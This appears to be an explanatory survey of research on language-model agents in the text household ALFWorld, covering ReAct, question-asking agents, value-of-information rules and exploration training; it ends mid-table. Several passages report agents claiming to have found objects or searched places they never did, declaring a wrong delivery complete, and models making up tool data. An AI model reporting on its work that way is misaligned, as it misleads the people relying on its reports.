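# How language-model agents in text-based households decide whether to ask or to act on what they know

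## Text households, and when a question is worth asking

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions. The model reads a description of its situation, writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command. Researchers often test such agents in simulated homes because household chores depend on facts that the agent lacks at the start. An agent told to put a mug on a side table has to find out where a mug is. It can search the room, and in some simulations it can also ask a person. The agent can err in two opposite ways, by asking about a mug it has already seen or by reaching for one in a drawer it has never opened.

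Most experiments on these errors use ALFWorld, a household simulated entirely in text, or a variant of it. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) combines TextWorld, an engine for text games, with ALFRED, a collection of chores in a three-dimensional simulator. Each of the 120 text rooms copies a room in ALFRED, and there are 30 each of kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms.

### The rules of ALFWorld

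An episode opens with an observation that lists the receptacles in the room and then states the task. A receptacle is any place that can hold an object, such as a drawer, a fridge or a table. Each has a number, so a bathroom might contain drawers 1 to 6, two sinks and a countertop. The list does not include the receptacles' contents.

The agent then issues commands. It can go to a receptacle, open or close it, take an object from it, and put an object in or on another one. It can also heat an object with a microwave, cool it with a fridge, clean it with a sink, and switch on a lamp. These are physical actions, which move the agent or change the household. Two other commands only return information: "examine" describes a place or object, and "inventory" lists what the agent is carrying. A command that fails or changes nothing returns "Nothing happens" without a reason, so the agent can't tell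 from the response whether it misspelled a command or tried to take a mug that isn't there.

The exact wording of a command can decide whether an agent succeeds in *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2021). Rozanov and Rei (2024), in *StateAct*, found that older versions accepted "put apple 1 in/on table 1" only with the string "in/on" intact, and that models often got this wrong. Some failures in older results are therefore probably syntax errors. The December 2024 release replaced this command with "move apple 1 to table 1". The prompt in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) uses the new wording and includes a warning that "Nothing happens" means failure. The *ALFWorld* code can also supply a list of the commands that are valid at each moment, which makes the game easier for an agent that receives it.

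In this bathroom episode from Shridhar and colleagues, the task is to put a clean cloth in the bathtub. The returned text has been shortened.

| Command | What comes back |
|---|---|
| go to drawer 5 | The drawer is closed |
| open drawer 5 | It holds a candle |
| close drawer 5 | Confirmation |
| go to countertop 1 | Two cloths, a soap bottle and a candle |
| take cloth 1 from countertop 1 | Confirmation |
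| go to sinkbasin 1 | The sink is empty |
| clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1 | Confirmation |
| go to bathtubbasin 1 | A bar of soap |
| put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1 | The task is complete |

The agent used its first three commands on a drawer that held nothing useful. It can see what is on a countertop as soon as it arrives, but a closed drawer takes one command to reach and another to open.

The simulator stores each state in full as a set of facts, for example that the agent is at the microwave, that the microwave is closed and that a mug is inside. The text returned to the agent doesn't mention the mug until the "open" command replaces the fact "closed" with "open". This fits the purpose of the text rooms, which Shridhar and colleagues built as practice for an agent that would later work from camera images, since such images don't show what is behind a closed cupboard door.

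General knowledge narrows the search somewhat. *ReAct* (2022), which introduced the most common way of prompting agents in ALFWorld, gives the example of a desk lamp, which is likely to be on a desk, shelf or dresser. But ALFWorld is less orderly than a real home. According to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the game engine allows each kind of object only in certain types of receptacle, and the object is equally likely to start in any receptacle of those types.

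All six types of task begin with finding something. They differ in what comes next.

| Task type | Example | After finding the object | Unseen test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Put a plate on the coffee table | Put it at the destination | 24 |
| Examine in light | Examine a book under the lamp | Switch on the lamp while holding it | 18 |
| Clean and place | Clean the knife and put it in the drawer | Wash it in a sink, then place it | 31 |
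| Heat and place | Heat a mug and put it on the coffee table | Use the microwave, then place it | 23 |
| Cool and place | Put a cool bottle on the countertop | Use the fridge, then place it | 21 |
| Pick two and place | Put two pencils in the drawer | Place it, then find and place another | 17 |

The last column adds up to 134 games, which are the standard test. "Unseen" means that the rooms do not occur among the 3,553 training games; a separate set of 140 games reuses familiar rooms. The usual score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the household reaches the state that the task requires. One game changes the overall score by about 0.7 percentage points and the score for pick-two tasks by almost six, so small differences on a single task type mean little.

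Shridhar and colleagues stopped an episode after 50 steps, and many later experiments keep that limit. It can be too low, since *ReAct* notes that a task can involve more than 50 locations and that even an expert may need more than 50 steps. Kumar and colleagues allow only 30. In their tests, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 solves nearly all of plain ALFWorld, and extra help with tracking objects mainly saves it a few steps. For models this strong, the success rate has little room to improve, so the number of steps or questions is more informative.

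### How models learn to play

A researcher can prompt a model with worked examples by placing a few complete episodes in the text it reads before it starts. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning on recorded episodes changes the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the moves in the recordings. In reinforcement learning, the model plays the games itself and receives a reward for success, and training makes the moves that led to reward more likely.

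Shridhar and colleagues tried reinforcement learning early on, without success. Their agent had to compose each command piece by piece, and they estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-piece command at about 7 in 10<sup>44</sup>. An agent that never completes a task gets no reward to learn from. They switched to training the agent to imitate a rule-based expert, a hand-written program that splits each task into subgoals and carries them out in order. Current language models write well-formed commands from the start, which removes most of this obstacle.

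### The redundant question and the ungrounded action

In plain ALFWorld, the agent has nobody to ask. Some variants add an answerer, either a person or, more often, a language model standing in for one. *ReSpAct* (2024) lets the agent think, speak to a user or act. *Asking Before Acting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lets it ask free-form questions, such as where the mug is. At any moment, the agent may or may not know the fact it needs, and it can either ask for that fact or act without asking.

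| | Agent asks | Agent acts on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent holds the fact** | Redundant question | Grounded action |
| **Agent lacks the fact** | Informative question | Ungrounded action |

In this table, an agent holds a fact if the fact is in its history, which consists of the earlier observations, actions, questions and answers that the model takes as input when it generates its next move. A question is redundant if the history already contains the answer and that answer is still true. An action is ungrounded if it relies on a fact that the agent has neither observed nor received from the answerer.

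The two errors have different consequences. A redundant question uses up a turn and some of the person's patience. An ungrounded action often just returns "Nothing happens", but it can also succeed at the wrong thing. If the person wanted a particular mug and the agent guessed wrong, the household ends up in the wrong state without any error message.

An agent that lacks a fact can also search for it. Kumar and colleagues use an older distinction between epistemic actions, which gather information, and pragmatic actions, which advance the task. Opening drawer 3 to see whether it holds a mug is a sensible epistemic action even if the drawer turns out to be empty, because the agent doesn't have to assume the mug is there. An agent that issues "take mug 1 from drawer 3" before opening the drawer is making that assumption. Commands such as "go to drawer 3" are harder to classify because they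 could be the start of a search or the result of a false belief. To tell which, someone counting errors has to look at the next command or at the reasoning step (text that the agent writes to itself before acting).

Facts can also go out of date. If the agent sees the mug on the desk and then carries it to the sink, its history contains both locations, but only the later one is still true. In a home with other people, someone else may have moved the mug while the agent was in another room. Asking about the mug again would then not be redundant, even if the question used the same words as the first. The definition therefore requires that the earlier answer still holds, and a program that only counts repeated questions will sometimes count good ones as errors.

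### A decision process with an answerer

Chen and colleagues put the choice between asking and acting into mathematical form. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and arrives at a new state, and in which the probabilities of what follows depend only on the present state and the action. To this they add a context that the agent cannot see. The pieces are:

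- $S$, the set of states, and $A$, the set of ordinary actions such as "open drawer 3".
- $C$, the set of possible contexts. One context $c$ is one way the hidden facts could be, for example that the mug is in drawer 3.
- $p(s' \mid s, a, c)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ when the context is $c$.
- $r(s, a, c)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the context is $c$.

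Because $c$ affects both the results of actions and the reward, an agent that knew $c$ could walk straight to the right drawer. Without an answerer it has to infer $c$ from the history by trial and error. Chen and colleagues therefore enlarge the model. They write $L_{ask}$ for all possible questions and $L_{ans}$ for all possible answers, and define

$$A^U = A \cup L_{ask}, \qquad S^U = S \cup L_{ans}.$$

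The symbol $\cup$ joins two sets. Questions become actions that the agent can choose, and answers become things that it can observe. The answerer is a function $H_c$, which takes a question and returns information, and which depends on the context because the right answer does. One equation then covers both kinds of move:

$$p_U(s' \mid s, a, c, H_c) = p(s' \mid s, a, c)\cdot \mathbb{1}_{a \in A} + p(H_c(a) = s')\cdot \mathbb{1}_{a \in L_{ask}}.$$

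Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the agent opens drawer 3, the first $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 and the household determines what the agent sees next. If it asks where the mug is, the second equals 1 and it next sees whatever the answerer returns. The full model also has a discount factor $\gamma$, which can make later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

The equation contains no memory and does not forbid asking the same question twice, and both features matter for the errors. After a question, the new state is the answer itself, and the agent keeps that answer only if it bases its later choices on the history, as the language models in these experiments do. The only penalty for repeating a question is the time it takes. Chen and colleagues say in words, though not in the equation, that the agent should ask only when it cannot work out the answer from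 its history.

Chen and colleagues explain that in ALFWorld $c$ stands mainly for the initial placement of objects. They concede that this stretches the notation a little, since the agent may move things. Taken literally, the notation implies that the answerer, $H_c$, would keep reporting where the mug was at the start, even after the agent had moved it.

### What a question is worth

The rule that Chen and colleagues give identifies unnecessary questions, but it doesn't determine whether a necessary question is worth asking, since the agent might find the mug just as easily by looking. Researchers decide that using the value of information, a concept from decision theory that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. The agent works out how well it could do after hearing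 each possible answer, then averages these values according to the answers' probabilities. It subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses much the same rule, under which the agent asks if and only if the value of asking, minus the penalty, exceeds the value of acting immediately.

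If a mug is equally likely to be in any of a room's nine closed receptacles, an agent that searches them in any order finds it at the fifth receptacle on average, since $(1 + 2 + \dots + 9)/9 = 5$. Checking each receptacle takes two steps, one to go there and one to open it, so the search takes 10 steps on average.

Now add an answerer who names the right receptacle 72.5% of the time, the accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured for their simulated answerer in a small check. The agent goes first to the place named. If the answer is right, it finds the mug after 2 steps. If the answer is wrong, it has spent 2 steps and must search the other eight receptacles, which takes another 9 steps on average, or 11 in all. The expected cost is

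$$0.725 \times 2 + 0.275 \times 11 \approx 4.5 \text{ steps},$$

plus the price of the question. Asking saves about 5.5 steps, so it pays as long as the question costs less than that. If a question takes up one turn and has no other cost, the agent comes out about 4.5 steps ahead.

For an answerer who is right with probability $p$, the same calculation gives a saving of $9p - 1$ steps. The saving is 8 steps when the answerer is always right and zero when $p = 1/9$, the accuracy of a random guess. If asking takes one step, any answerer who is right more than two times in nine is worth consulting. Even an unreliable answerer can therefore be worth asking, provided that the agent checks the answer and keeps searching when it is wrong.

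Real ALFWorld rooms usually take fewer steps to search than this one. If five of the nine places are open surfaces that the agent can inspect in one step, and it tries those first, the average search falls to about 6 steps. If two of the nine closed receptacles each hold a mug and either will do, the average falls to 6.7. Both changes lower the maximum number of steps an agent should spend to get an answer.

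The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. Suppose the agent has already opened seven of the nine closed receptacles without success. Searching the last two takes 3 steps on average. An answerer who picks the right one of the two 72.5% of the time reduces that average to 2.55, which saves less than half a step. Asking takes a whole step, so the question is no longer worth asking, even though it would not be redundant, since the agent still lacks the fact.

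If the agent has seen the mug and the mug has not moved, asking where it is has no value, because an agent that trusts what it saw would go to the same receptacle whatever the answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general principle that an answer cannot have positive information value if it changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor its permissions, nor the value of its later actions. If asking carries any penalty, such a question leaves the agent worse off. An agent that follows this rule perfectly can still ask redundant questions, because it estimates their value from its own beliefs. If the model overlooks the line in its history where the mug appeared, it will value the question as if it had never seen the mug, and ask.

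Asking regains some of its value if the mug may have moved. Let $q$ be the probability that someone has moved it to one of the other eight receptacles, all equally likely. Going to the remembered place first and searching the rest if necessary takes $2 + 9q$ steps on average. Asking someone who is always right reduces that to 2, saving $9q$ steps. If the question itself counts as one step, asking is worthwhile again when $q$ exceeds $1/9$.

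## Agents that search without asking: ReAct and its successors

In plain ALFWorld, an agent that doesn't know where the mug is has to look for it. Most agents there use ReAct or a similar method, in which the model writes reasoning steps between its commands. These steps can help the agent keep track of what it has seen, but they can also contain false statements, which the agent may then act on.

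### How ReAct works

*ReAct* describes the method as an enlarged set of moves. If $A$ is the set of ordinary commands and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible text, the agent chooses from

$$\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}.$$

A move from $\mathcal{L}$ is a reasoning step. It changes nothing in the household, and the simulator returns only "OK," but the step is added to the history. If $h_t$ is the history at step $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ is the reasoning step, the next history is $h_{t+1} = (h_t, \hat{a}_t)$. When the model picks its next command, its input therefore includes its earlier reasoning as well as the simulator's observations.

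The model learns the format from worked examples. For each type of task, the researchers added reasoning steps by hand to three training episodes. In these steps, the agent splits the task into subgoals, notes when one is finished, chooses the next and suggests where an object is likely to be. In the cleaning example, the agent lists likely places for a lettuce, checks the fridge, sees a lettuce on the dining table and writes "Now I find a lettuce (1). Next, I need to take it," a phrase that appears again in later failures.

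### The same prompts without reasoning

The main experiment used PaLM-540B, a Google language model. Each prompt contained two of the three examples in some order, which gives six prompts per task type. The comparison agent's prompts used the same examples with the reasoning steps deleted, so both agents learned from the same games and commands. Both then played the 134 unseen games. A third agent wrote reasoning steps that could mention only the goal and the current subgoal.

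| Success rate (%) | Place | Clean | Heat | Cool | Examine | Pick two | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, best of six | 88 | 42 | 74 | 67 | 72 | 41 | 45 |
| ReAct, average | 65 | 39 | 83 | 76 | 55 | 24 | 57 |
| ReAct, best of six | 92 | 58 | 96 | 86 | 78 | 41 | 71 |
| Goal and subgoal only, best of six | 62 | 68 | 87 | 57 | 39 | 33 | 53 |

The worst ReAct run completed 48% of tasks, more than the best run without reasoning. GPT-3 completed 78.4% using the prompts that had worked best for PaLM. The agent that Shridhar and colleagues had trained by imitation, on 100,000 expert episodes per task type, completed 37%.

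The size of ReAct's advantage is less certain than the last column suggests. The task scores in the first row, weighted by the number of games of each type, average about 64% rather than the overall figure of 45%, probably because each task score comes from whichever prompt did best on that task. The same calculation for ReAct gives about 76%, which makes the gap 12 points instead of 26. The prompt for cleaning tasks that was meant to have no reasoning also still contains one reasoning step, apparently by oversight.

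*ReAct* shows runs of all three agents on one game, in which the task is to put a clean knife on a countertop. The agent without reasoning picks up a knife and tries to wash it at a countertop before going to the sink, and nothing happens. It then moves between the countertops, trying to take a second knife while still holding the first, or to take the first knife again from where it found it, and never recovers. After picking up the knife, the ReAct agent writes that it needs to go to the sink next, and it finishes the task.

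The successful run contains an error too. On its way to the knife, the ReAct agent walked up to three closed cabinets and three closed drawers and opened none of them. It succeeded because a knife happened to be on a countertop, so the error did not lower its success rate.

The third agent, which restates its goal or subgoal before almost every command, writes "I need to find a clean knife." It then picks up the unwashed knife, puts it on the countertop and keeps trying to put it there again. The researchers suspect that the phrase "clean knife" led the model to treat the knife as already washed. Frequently restating the situation therefore does not prevent such errors if the restatement leaves out what has and hasn't happened.

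*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's benefits appear when the prompt's examples are specific to the task instance, and it questions whether the gains reflect reasoning at all. An agent that mostly copies the pattern of its examples would likely repeat their phrases even when they aren't true.

### False statements in failed episodes

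Chen and colleagues give an example of this failure from their runs of ReAct with GPT-3.5 and with Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The task is to put a mug on a side table. The agent decides that a mug is probably in one of the four drawers or on one of the two side tables. It opens drawer 1, finds a phone, and writes "Now I find a mug (1). Next, I need to take it." Without trying to take anything, it moves on to drawer 2, finds a credit card, and writes that it has found another mug. By the end of the episode it has announced a mug 23 times without seeing one, and it has gone to drawer 1 four times. Three mugs are on the dining table, which it never visits.

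The announcement is the lettuce sentence from the worked example with the noun changed. The copying is easier to see in another episode, where the agent is looking for a spray bottle. It opens four drawers without finding one and after each writes "Now I find a spraybottle (not). Next, I need to take it." The agent seems to recognize that the bottle isn't there but to force that fact into a sentence meant for finding it. This time it goes on to find the bottle on a dresser and completes the task.

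In the second failure, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on a dining table. Before it moves, it writes that it has already checked stove burner 2 and countertops 1 to 3, though the room has only two countertops. It goes to cabinet 9, finds it closed, and concludes that there is no egg inside. It does the same at cabinet 10. After one look at a dining table, it declares that it has checked all the remaining places. It never goes to the fridge, and instead walks back and forth between the two countertops, visiting them 19 times in all, reasoning that an egg might be hidden under a mug or a knife.

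The third failure comes from a variant that sets several tasks in a row in the same room. The agent first has to move a phone, and it starts by asserting that drawers 1 and 2 contain no phone, although it has looked in neither. The assertion was probably also false, because the room appears to be the one from the mug episode, where drawer 1 did contain a phone. The agent finds a different phone in drawer 3 and takes it to the dining table, where the simulator lists two pens among the objects. The next task is to put a pen on a side table. The agent goes elsewhere, finds a pencil, identifies it as a pencil, and delivers it instead. It then writes that the task is complete and wanders about for the rest of the episode, remarking that the room is clean and passing the two pens four more times.

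| Error | What the agent wrote or did | What its history contained |
|---|---|---|
| Invented observation | Announced a mug at drawer 1 | A phone in drawer 1 |
| Invented search | Claimed to have checked a stove burner and three countertops | No physical actions yet |
| Invented search | Concluded that cabinet 9 held no egg | Cabinet 9 was closed |
| Mistaken identity | Delivered a pencil as the pen | Two pens on the dining table |

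The pen episode also involves forgetting. The agent searched again for a fact it already had, which is like asking a question it could already answer.

Someone who reads only the commands would catch the pencil error but miss most of the others. In the mug episode the agent never issues a "take" command, so it never tries to pick up a mug that isn't there. Its false statements show up only as a bad search that skips the dining table and keeps returning to the drawers. A researcher has to compare each reasoning step with the latest observation to count invented observations, and compare the places the agent says it has checked with those it has actually opened to count invented searches.

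### Whether reasoning prevents the error or causes it

In the knife game, reasoning prevented an ungrounded action. The strongest evidence that reasoning can also cause one comes from a small intervention in *ReAct*. In one failed episode, a person deleted a false sentence from one reasoning step and added hints to a later one. The model then continued from the edited history and completed the task. The household and the model's parameters were unchanged, so the edits made the difference. However, this is only one episode, and the hints may have helped as much as the deletion.

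The way ReAct builds its history makes this kind of error plausible. The simulator returns "OK" after any remark, true or false, and the remark stays in the text that the model reads before each later move. If the agent wrongly writes that it has checked the countertops, the reply does not correct it.

Letting a model look things up does reduce invention in other settings. When the researchers sorted failures on Wikipedia questions by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of a model that reasoned without searching, and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures. These included repeating earlier thoughts and actions, which the researchers suspected happened because the model always chose the most probable next word. A later model also repeated itself in ALFWorld. In *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), a ReAct agent that had failed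 to get a desk lamp looked for a CD only in places it had already searched.

More reasoning did not clearly improve results. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* compared ordinary language models with "large reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. All of them used ReAct prompts on the same 55 ALFWorld tasks, so even the ordinary models wrote out some reasoning. The ordinary models did slightly better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 52 tasks, GPT-4o 49 and Llama 3.1 70B 46. Among the reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49, DeepSeek-R1 46 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 43, while two weaker ones solved 16 and 3. With only 55 tasks, the three-task difference between the best model of each kind could easily be due to chance.

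In the same study, reasoning models did far better than other models on written planning problems. DeepSeek-R1 produced a correct plan 94% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. The prompts for those problems include the objectives and constraints, so a model can make progress by thinking, whereas an agent in a household can't find out what is in a closed drawer that way.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also did badly at using software tools, scoring 16% on a test of writing correct tool calls, where GPT-4o scored 89%. The researchers traced this to a habit of making up data when the real results were unavailable. These models are far stronger than the agent that reported a mug when the drawer held a phone, but they made much the same error.

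### Exploring before the task

If the trouble is that agents search badly, one remedy is to train them to search. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, first measured how well agents explore when they have nothing else to do. They placed each agent in a room without a task and asked it to learn as much as it could in up to 100 steps. For each room they had a list of $M$ checkpoints $c_1, \dots, c_M$, such as places to reach and objects to find. An agent's score is the share of them that it covers in its exploration $\tau$:

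$$\mathrm{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the agent found checkpoint $c_i$ and 0 if it didn't. A summary of what each explorer had learned then went into the prompt of a fixed agent, the small model Qwen3-4B, which had to carry out a task. The last column gives the change in that agent's success rate in percentage points.

| Explorer in ALFWorld | Steps used | Checkpoints found | Effect on the second agent |
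|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 19.3% | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 11.8 | 11.2% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2 | 35.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 35.5 | 32.8% | −0.5 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 22.5 | 36.8% | −1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.8 | 52.3% | +1.9 |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 61.9 | 96.8% | +6.3 |

The small models stopped long before they ran out of steps. Training them on tasks, with a reward only for success, made them explore less. In ALFWorld, exploration fell clearly for Qwen2.5-7B and slightly for Qwen3-4B, though Qwen3-4B's average over three environments fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. Part of the drop may occur because an agent trained to finish tasks stops when it has none. But the notes from poor explorers made the second agent slightly worse, which suggests that a partial account of a room can mislead, since an agent that reads about two cabinets and a countertop may neglect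 the fridge.

Ye and colleagues then trained agents both to complete tasks and to explore, with five task attempts for every exploration attempt. They used a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts from the same starting point and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The reward for exploration was the share of checkpoints found.

With this mixed training, Qwen3-4B completed 90.5% of ALFWorld tasks, against 84.6% after training on tasks alone. Letting it explore the room before each task raised the figure to 92.7%. Qwen2.5-7B completed 94.4% after training on tasks alone, 96.9% after mixed training, and 98.5% when it also explored first. Most of Qwen3-4B's gain came from better habits during the task. The exploration phase added about two points, but it takes extra steps that the success rate doesn't reflect. Exploration can also lower performance when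 it is too short. With only 10 steps to explore, even the agent with mixed training produced notes that reduced the second agent's success rate.

### Penalising repeated observations

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, left the task in place and changed the reward. Their agent pays a small penalty whenever the simulator returns text that it has already returned in that episode. If $s_t$ is the set of observations so far, $o_{t+1}$ is the next one and $b$ is the size of the penalty, the extra reward is

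$$r_t = \begin{cases} -b & \text{if } o_{t+1} \in s_t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The total penalty for an episode with $L$ observations, $n$ of them distinct, is $b(L-n)$. The researchers set $b$ to one fortieth of the reward for success. They gave no bonus for new observations because an agent chasing novelty might drift from its task.

The rule also covers failed commands. The first "Nothing happens" in an episode is new and draws no penalty, but every later one counts as a repeat, whatever command caused it. In the mug episode, the rule would have penalized 14 of the agent's 25 physical actions. All 14 were return visits to drawers, side tables and the bed.

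The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and compared it with GiGPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning method that they retrained themselves. Both agents played the same 128 episodes in familiar rooms and another 128 in unseen rooms.

| | GiGPO, familiar | Penalty, familiar | GiGPO, unseen | Penalty, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89.1% | 95.3% | 82.8% | 94.5% |
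| Target object found | 91.4% | 96.9% | 88.3% | 97.7% |
| Distinct places visited | 3.66 | 5.16 | 4.22 | 5.80 |
| Moves to a place already visited | 31.5% | 18.9% | 35.4% | 22.1% |
| Repeated observations | 16.7% | 8.7% | 20.8% | 9.4% |

In the familiar rooms, the new agent found the target in 124 episodes and GiGPO in 117. This modest gap grows to 12 episodes in the unseen rooms. The two agents also differ in their underlying training method, so the table can't isolate the effect of the penalty. In a second experiment that isolates it better, Dupty and colleagues trained two otherwise identical agents for 100 steps, one with the penalty and one without. In unseen rooms, the penalty raised the share of episodes in which the agent found the target from 64.8% to 85.9%, and the success rate from 34.4% to 52.3%. They did only one training run for each setting.

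ALFWorld's lists of valid commands also allow a rough count of ungrounded actions. In the familiar rooms, GiGPO issued 202 "take" commands, of which about 13 were invalid. The agent with the penalty issued 183, all of them valid. A "take" can also be invalid for other reasons, such as the agent already holding something. The agent with the penalty did worse on "put" commands: about 14 of its 179 were invalid, against one of GiGPO's 176.

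The penalty discourages useful checks in a home where others move things. An agent that goes back to see whether the mug is still on the desk is penalized if the mug is there, because the text is the same as before. Such checks are rarely useful in ALFWorld, where only the agent moves things.

### Which of the early failures persist

Loops are still common among small models trained only to finish tasks. In the failed episodes that Ye and colleagues analysed, such an agent had a repeated-action rate of 63.4% and never recovered from an error. Mixed training cut that rate to 24.9% and raised the recovery rate to 20.1%. GiGPO's failures look similar, and 72% of observations in familiar rooms are repeats. The figure is 27% when the agent with the penalty fails, and that agent is usually still looking at new things when it runs out of steps.

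Agents also still sometimes ignore what they have just seen when they reason. Dupty and colleagues show a trained agent doing this as it goes back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. Neither 2026 study counts how often this happens, or how often an agent claims a search it never made or takes the wrong kind of object. The penalty depends only on what the simulator returns, so it doesn't directly address false statements. For example, an agent that opens a new drawer, sees a phone and says it sees a mug is not penalized.

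Incomplete search seems to be mainly a weakness of smaller models. Claude-Opus-4.5 found nearly every checkpoint without special training, which fits Sonnet 4.6's near-perfect success rate in plain ALFWorld. Dupty and colleagues expect larger models to show fewer of the failures they describe. But even a perfect searcher uses up steps to learn what it needs, and in these experiments it could not ask someone who already knew.

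## Asking where an object is: Asking Before Acting

Asking Before Acting, a method by Chen and colleagues, keeps ReAct's written reasoning and adds asking someone a question to the actions the agent can take. In the basic version, the model learns when and how to ask from two example episodes in its prompt.

### How the prompt teaches a model to ask

The researchers created the examples by playing the game themselves. Whenever they wrote a question, they looked up the answer in the simulator and entered it as the reply. They also added reasoning steps, including one before each question that states what the agent needs and doesn't know. An agent that follows this pattern writes, for example, "But where is the mug? Let me ask that person."

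At every move, the model reads the two examples, the task and the history so far. Vicuna-7B doesn't write its commands freely. A program calculates the probability that the model gives to each available command and picks the most probable one. Let $\tau^1$ and $\tau^2$ be the examples, $\tau_t$ the task and history at step $t$, and $e_i$ the $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of a command $a$ with $|a|$ tokens. The choice is

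$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \prod_{i=1}^{|a|} \pi(e_i \mid \tau^1, \tau^2, \tau_t, e_{1:i-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a token, given everything before it. The program can't score every possible question, because there is no limit to their number, so it scores the single word "ask" instead. If "ask" wins, the model writes the question in its own words.

This rule favours asking when the model is unsure where to look. Suppose the model assigns 20% probability to asking and splits the other 80% evenly among "go to" commands for nine receptacles. Each "go to" command then gets about 9%, so the rule picks "ask" even though the model gave searching four times the probability. The effect is probably small, since a model that has just written "Let me ask that person" will almost certainly ask.

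One of the published episodes has the same room and task as ReAct's failed search for a mug. The agent writes that it has to find a mug and put it on a side table, and that it doesn't know where the mug is. It asks, and the answerer replies that mugs 1, 2 and 3 are on the dining table. The agent plans to fetch mug 1, goes to the dining table and sees all three. It then writes "Now I find the mug 1." ReAct kept writing nearly the same sentence in front of drawers without mugs, but here it is true. The agent takes mug 1, goes to side table 1 and puts it down.

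The episode consists of one question, four reasoning steps and four physical actions, the fewest that can complete this task. ReAct, searching on its own, used 25 physical actions and failed.

### Results with GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B

The main experiment used models that are now several generations old. The table gives average success rates.

| | ReAct, familiar rooms | Asking, familiar rooms | ReAct, unfamiliar rooms | Asking, unfamiliar rooms |
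|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 84% | 65% | 85% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 56% | 6% | 48% |

Asking also cut the average number of physical actions per episode from 13.1 to 6.3. Even if a question counted as six physical actions, an agent that asked one per episode would still have taken fewer actions on average.

With Vicuna-7B, asking improved the success rate on all six task types, but none rose above 61%. The simplest type, which only involves moving an object, had the lowest success rate in unfamiliar rooms, at 37%. Cleaning tasks, which take more steps, reached 51%, so task length alone doesn't explain the remaining failures.

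The benefit of asking seems to shrink as models get better at searching. In *ReSpAct*, being able to speak to a simulated user raised Llama 3.1 405B's score from 50.0% to 67.2%, but GPT-4o's only from 79.4% to 85.3%. But some newer models still do only moderately well with a plain ReAct prompt. In *ACCORD* (2026), GPT-5-mini completed 70.6% of 109 tasks in unseen rooms with that prompt, and Qwen3.5-27B completed 80.7%.

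Trained agents have much less to gain from asking. The two agents that Dupty and colleagues compared rarely failed to find the target in familiar rooms. They searched only 2.3 and 3.2 places on average before finding it, so knowing the location in advance would have saved them just a few steps.

### How much of the gain comes from the answers

The ReAct agent could not ask anyone, so comparing it with Asking Before Acting does not separate the benefit of knowing where the object is from the skill of deciding when to ask. That skill may hardly matter in plain ALFWorld, because the agent starts each episode knowing almost nothing about what the receptacles contain, and a question about the object's location is then almost never redundant. In the published episodes of plain ALFWorld, the agent asks before it has looked anywhere. A short program could do the same by filling in the object's name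 in "Where is the ...?" and sending that first.

Useful controls would therefore include an agent that always asked this fixed question and a ReAct agent whose prompt gave the object's location. If either did as well as the agent that decides for itself, the answers alone would explain the gain. An agent that asked at random moments would help show whether timing matters. Chen and colleagues compared their agent only with ReAct and with the imitation-trained agent of Shridhar and colleagues, neither of which had an answerer.

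*ReSpAct* includes one of these controls. With GPT-4o, ReAct with information about the object's location averaged 83.6%, between plain ReAct and the agent that could ask. On these figures, the information accounts for 4.2 of the 5.9 points gained, and the remaining 1.7 points are about two games out of 134.

That split is uncertain, however. Weighting the score for each task type by its number of games gives averages of about 80%, 83% and 85%, which divides the gain roughly in half. The control may also have received weaker information than the agent that asked, because *ReSpAct* describes that information as "location priors", which could mean likely places rather than the object's true location. The agent that asked could also ask about other things, such as which two of four tissue boxes the user wanted.

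*DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) has a fuller set of controls, in a visual household. It adapts the ALFRED simulator so that an agent can ask where an object is, what it looks like or which way to turn. One model carries out the task and another chooses the questions. The second model first learned to imitate questions that people had picked, then trained with a reward for success and a penalty for each question equal to the penalty for five steps.

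| How the agent got answers | Success rate, unseen rooms | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 18.3% | 0 |
| Random type of question | 27.9% | 0.81 |
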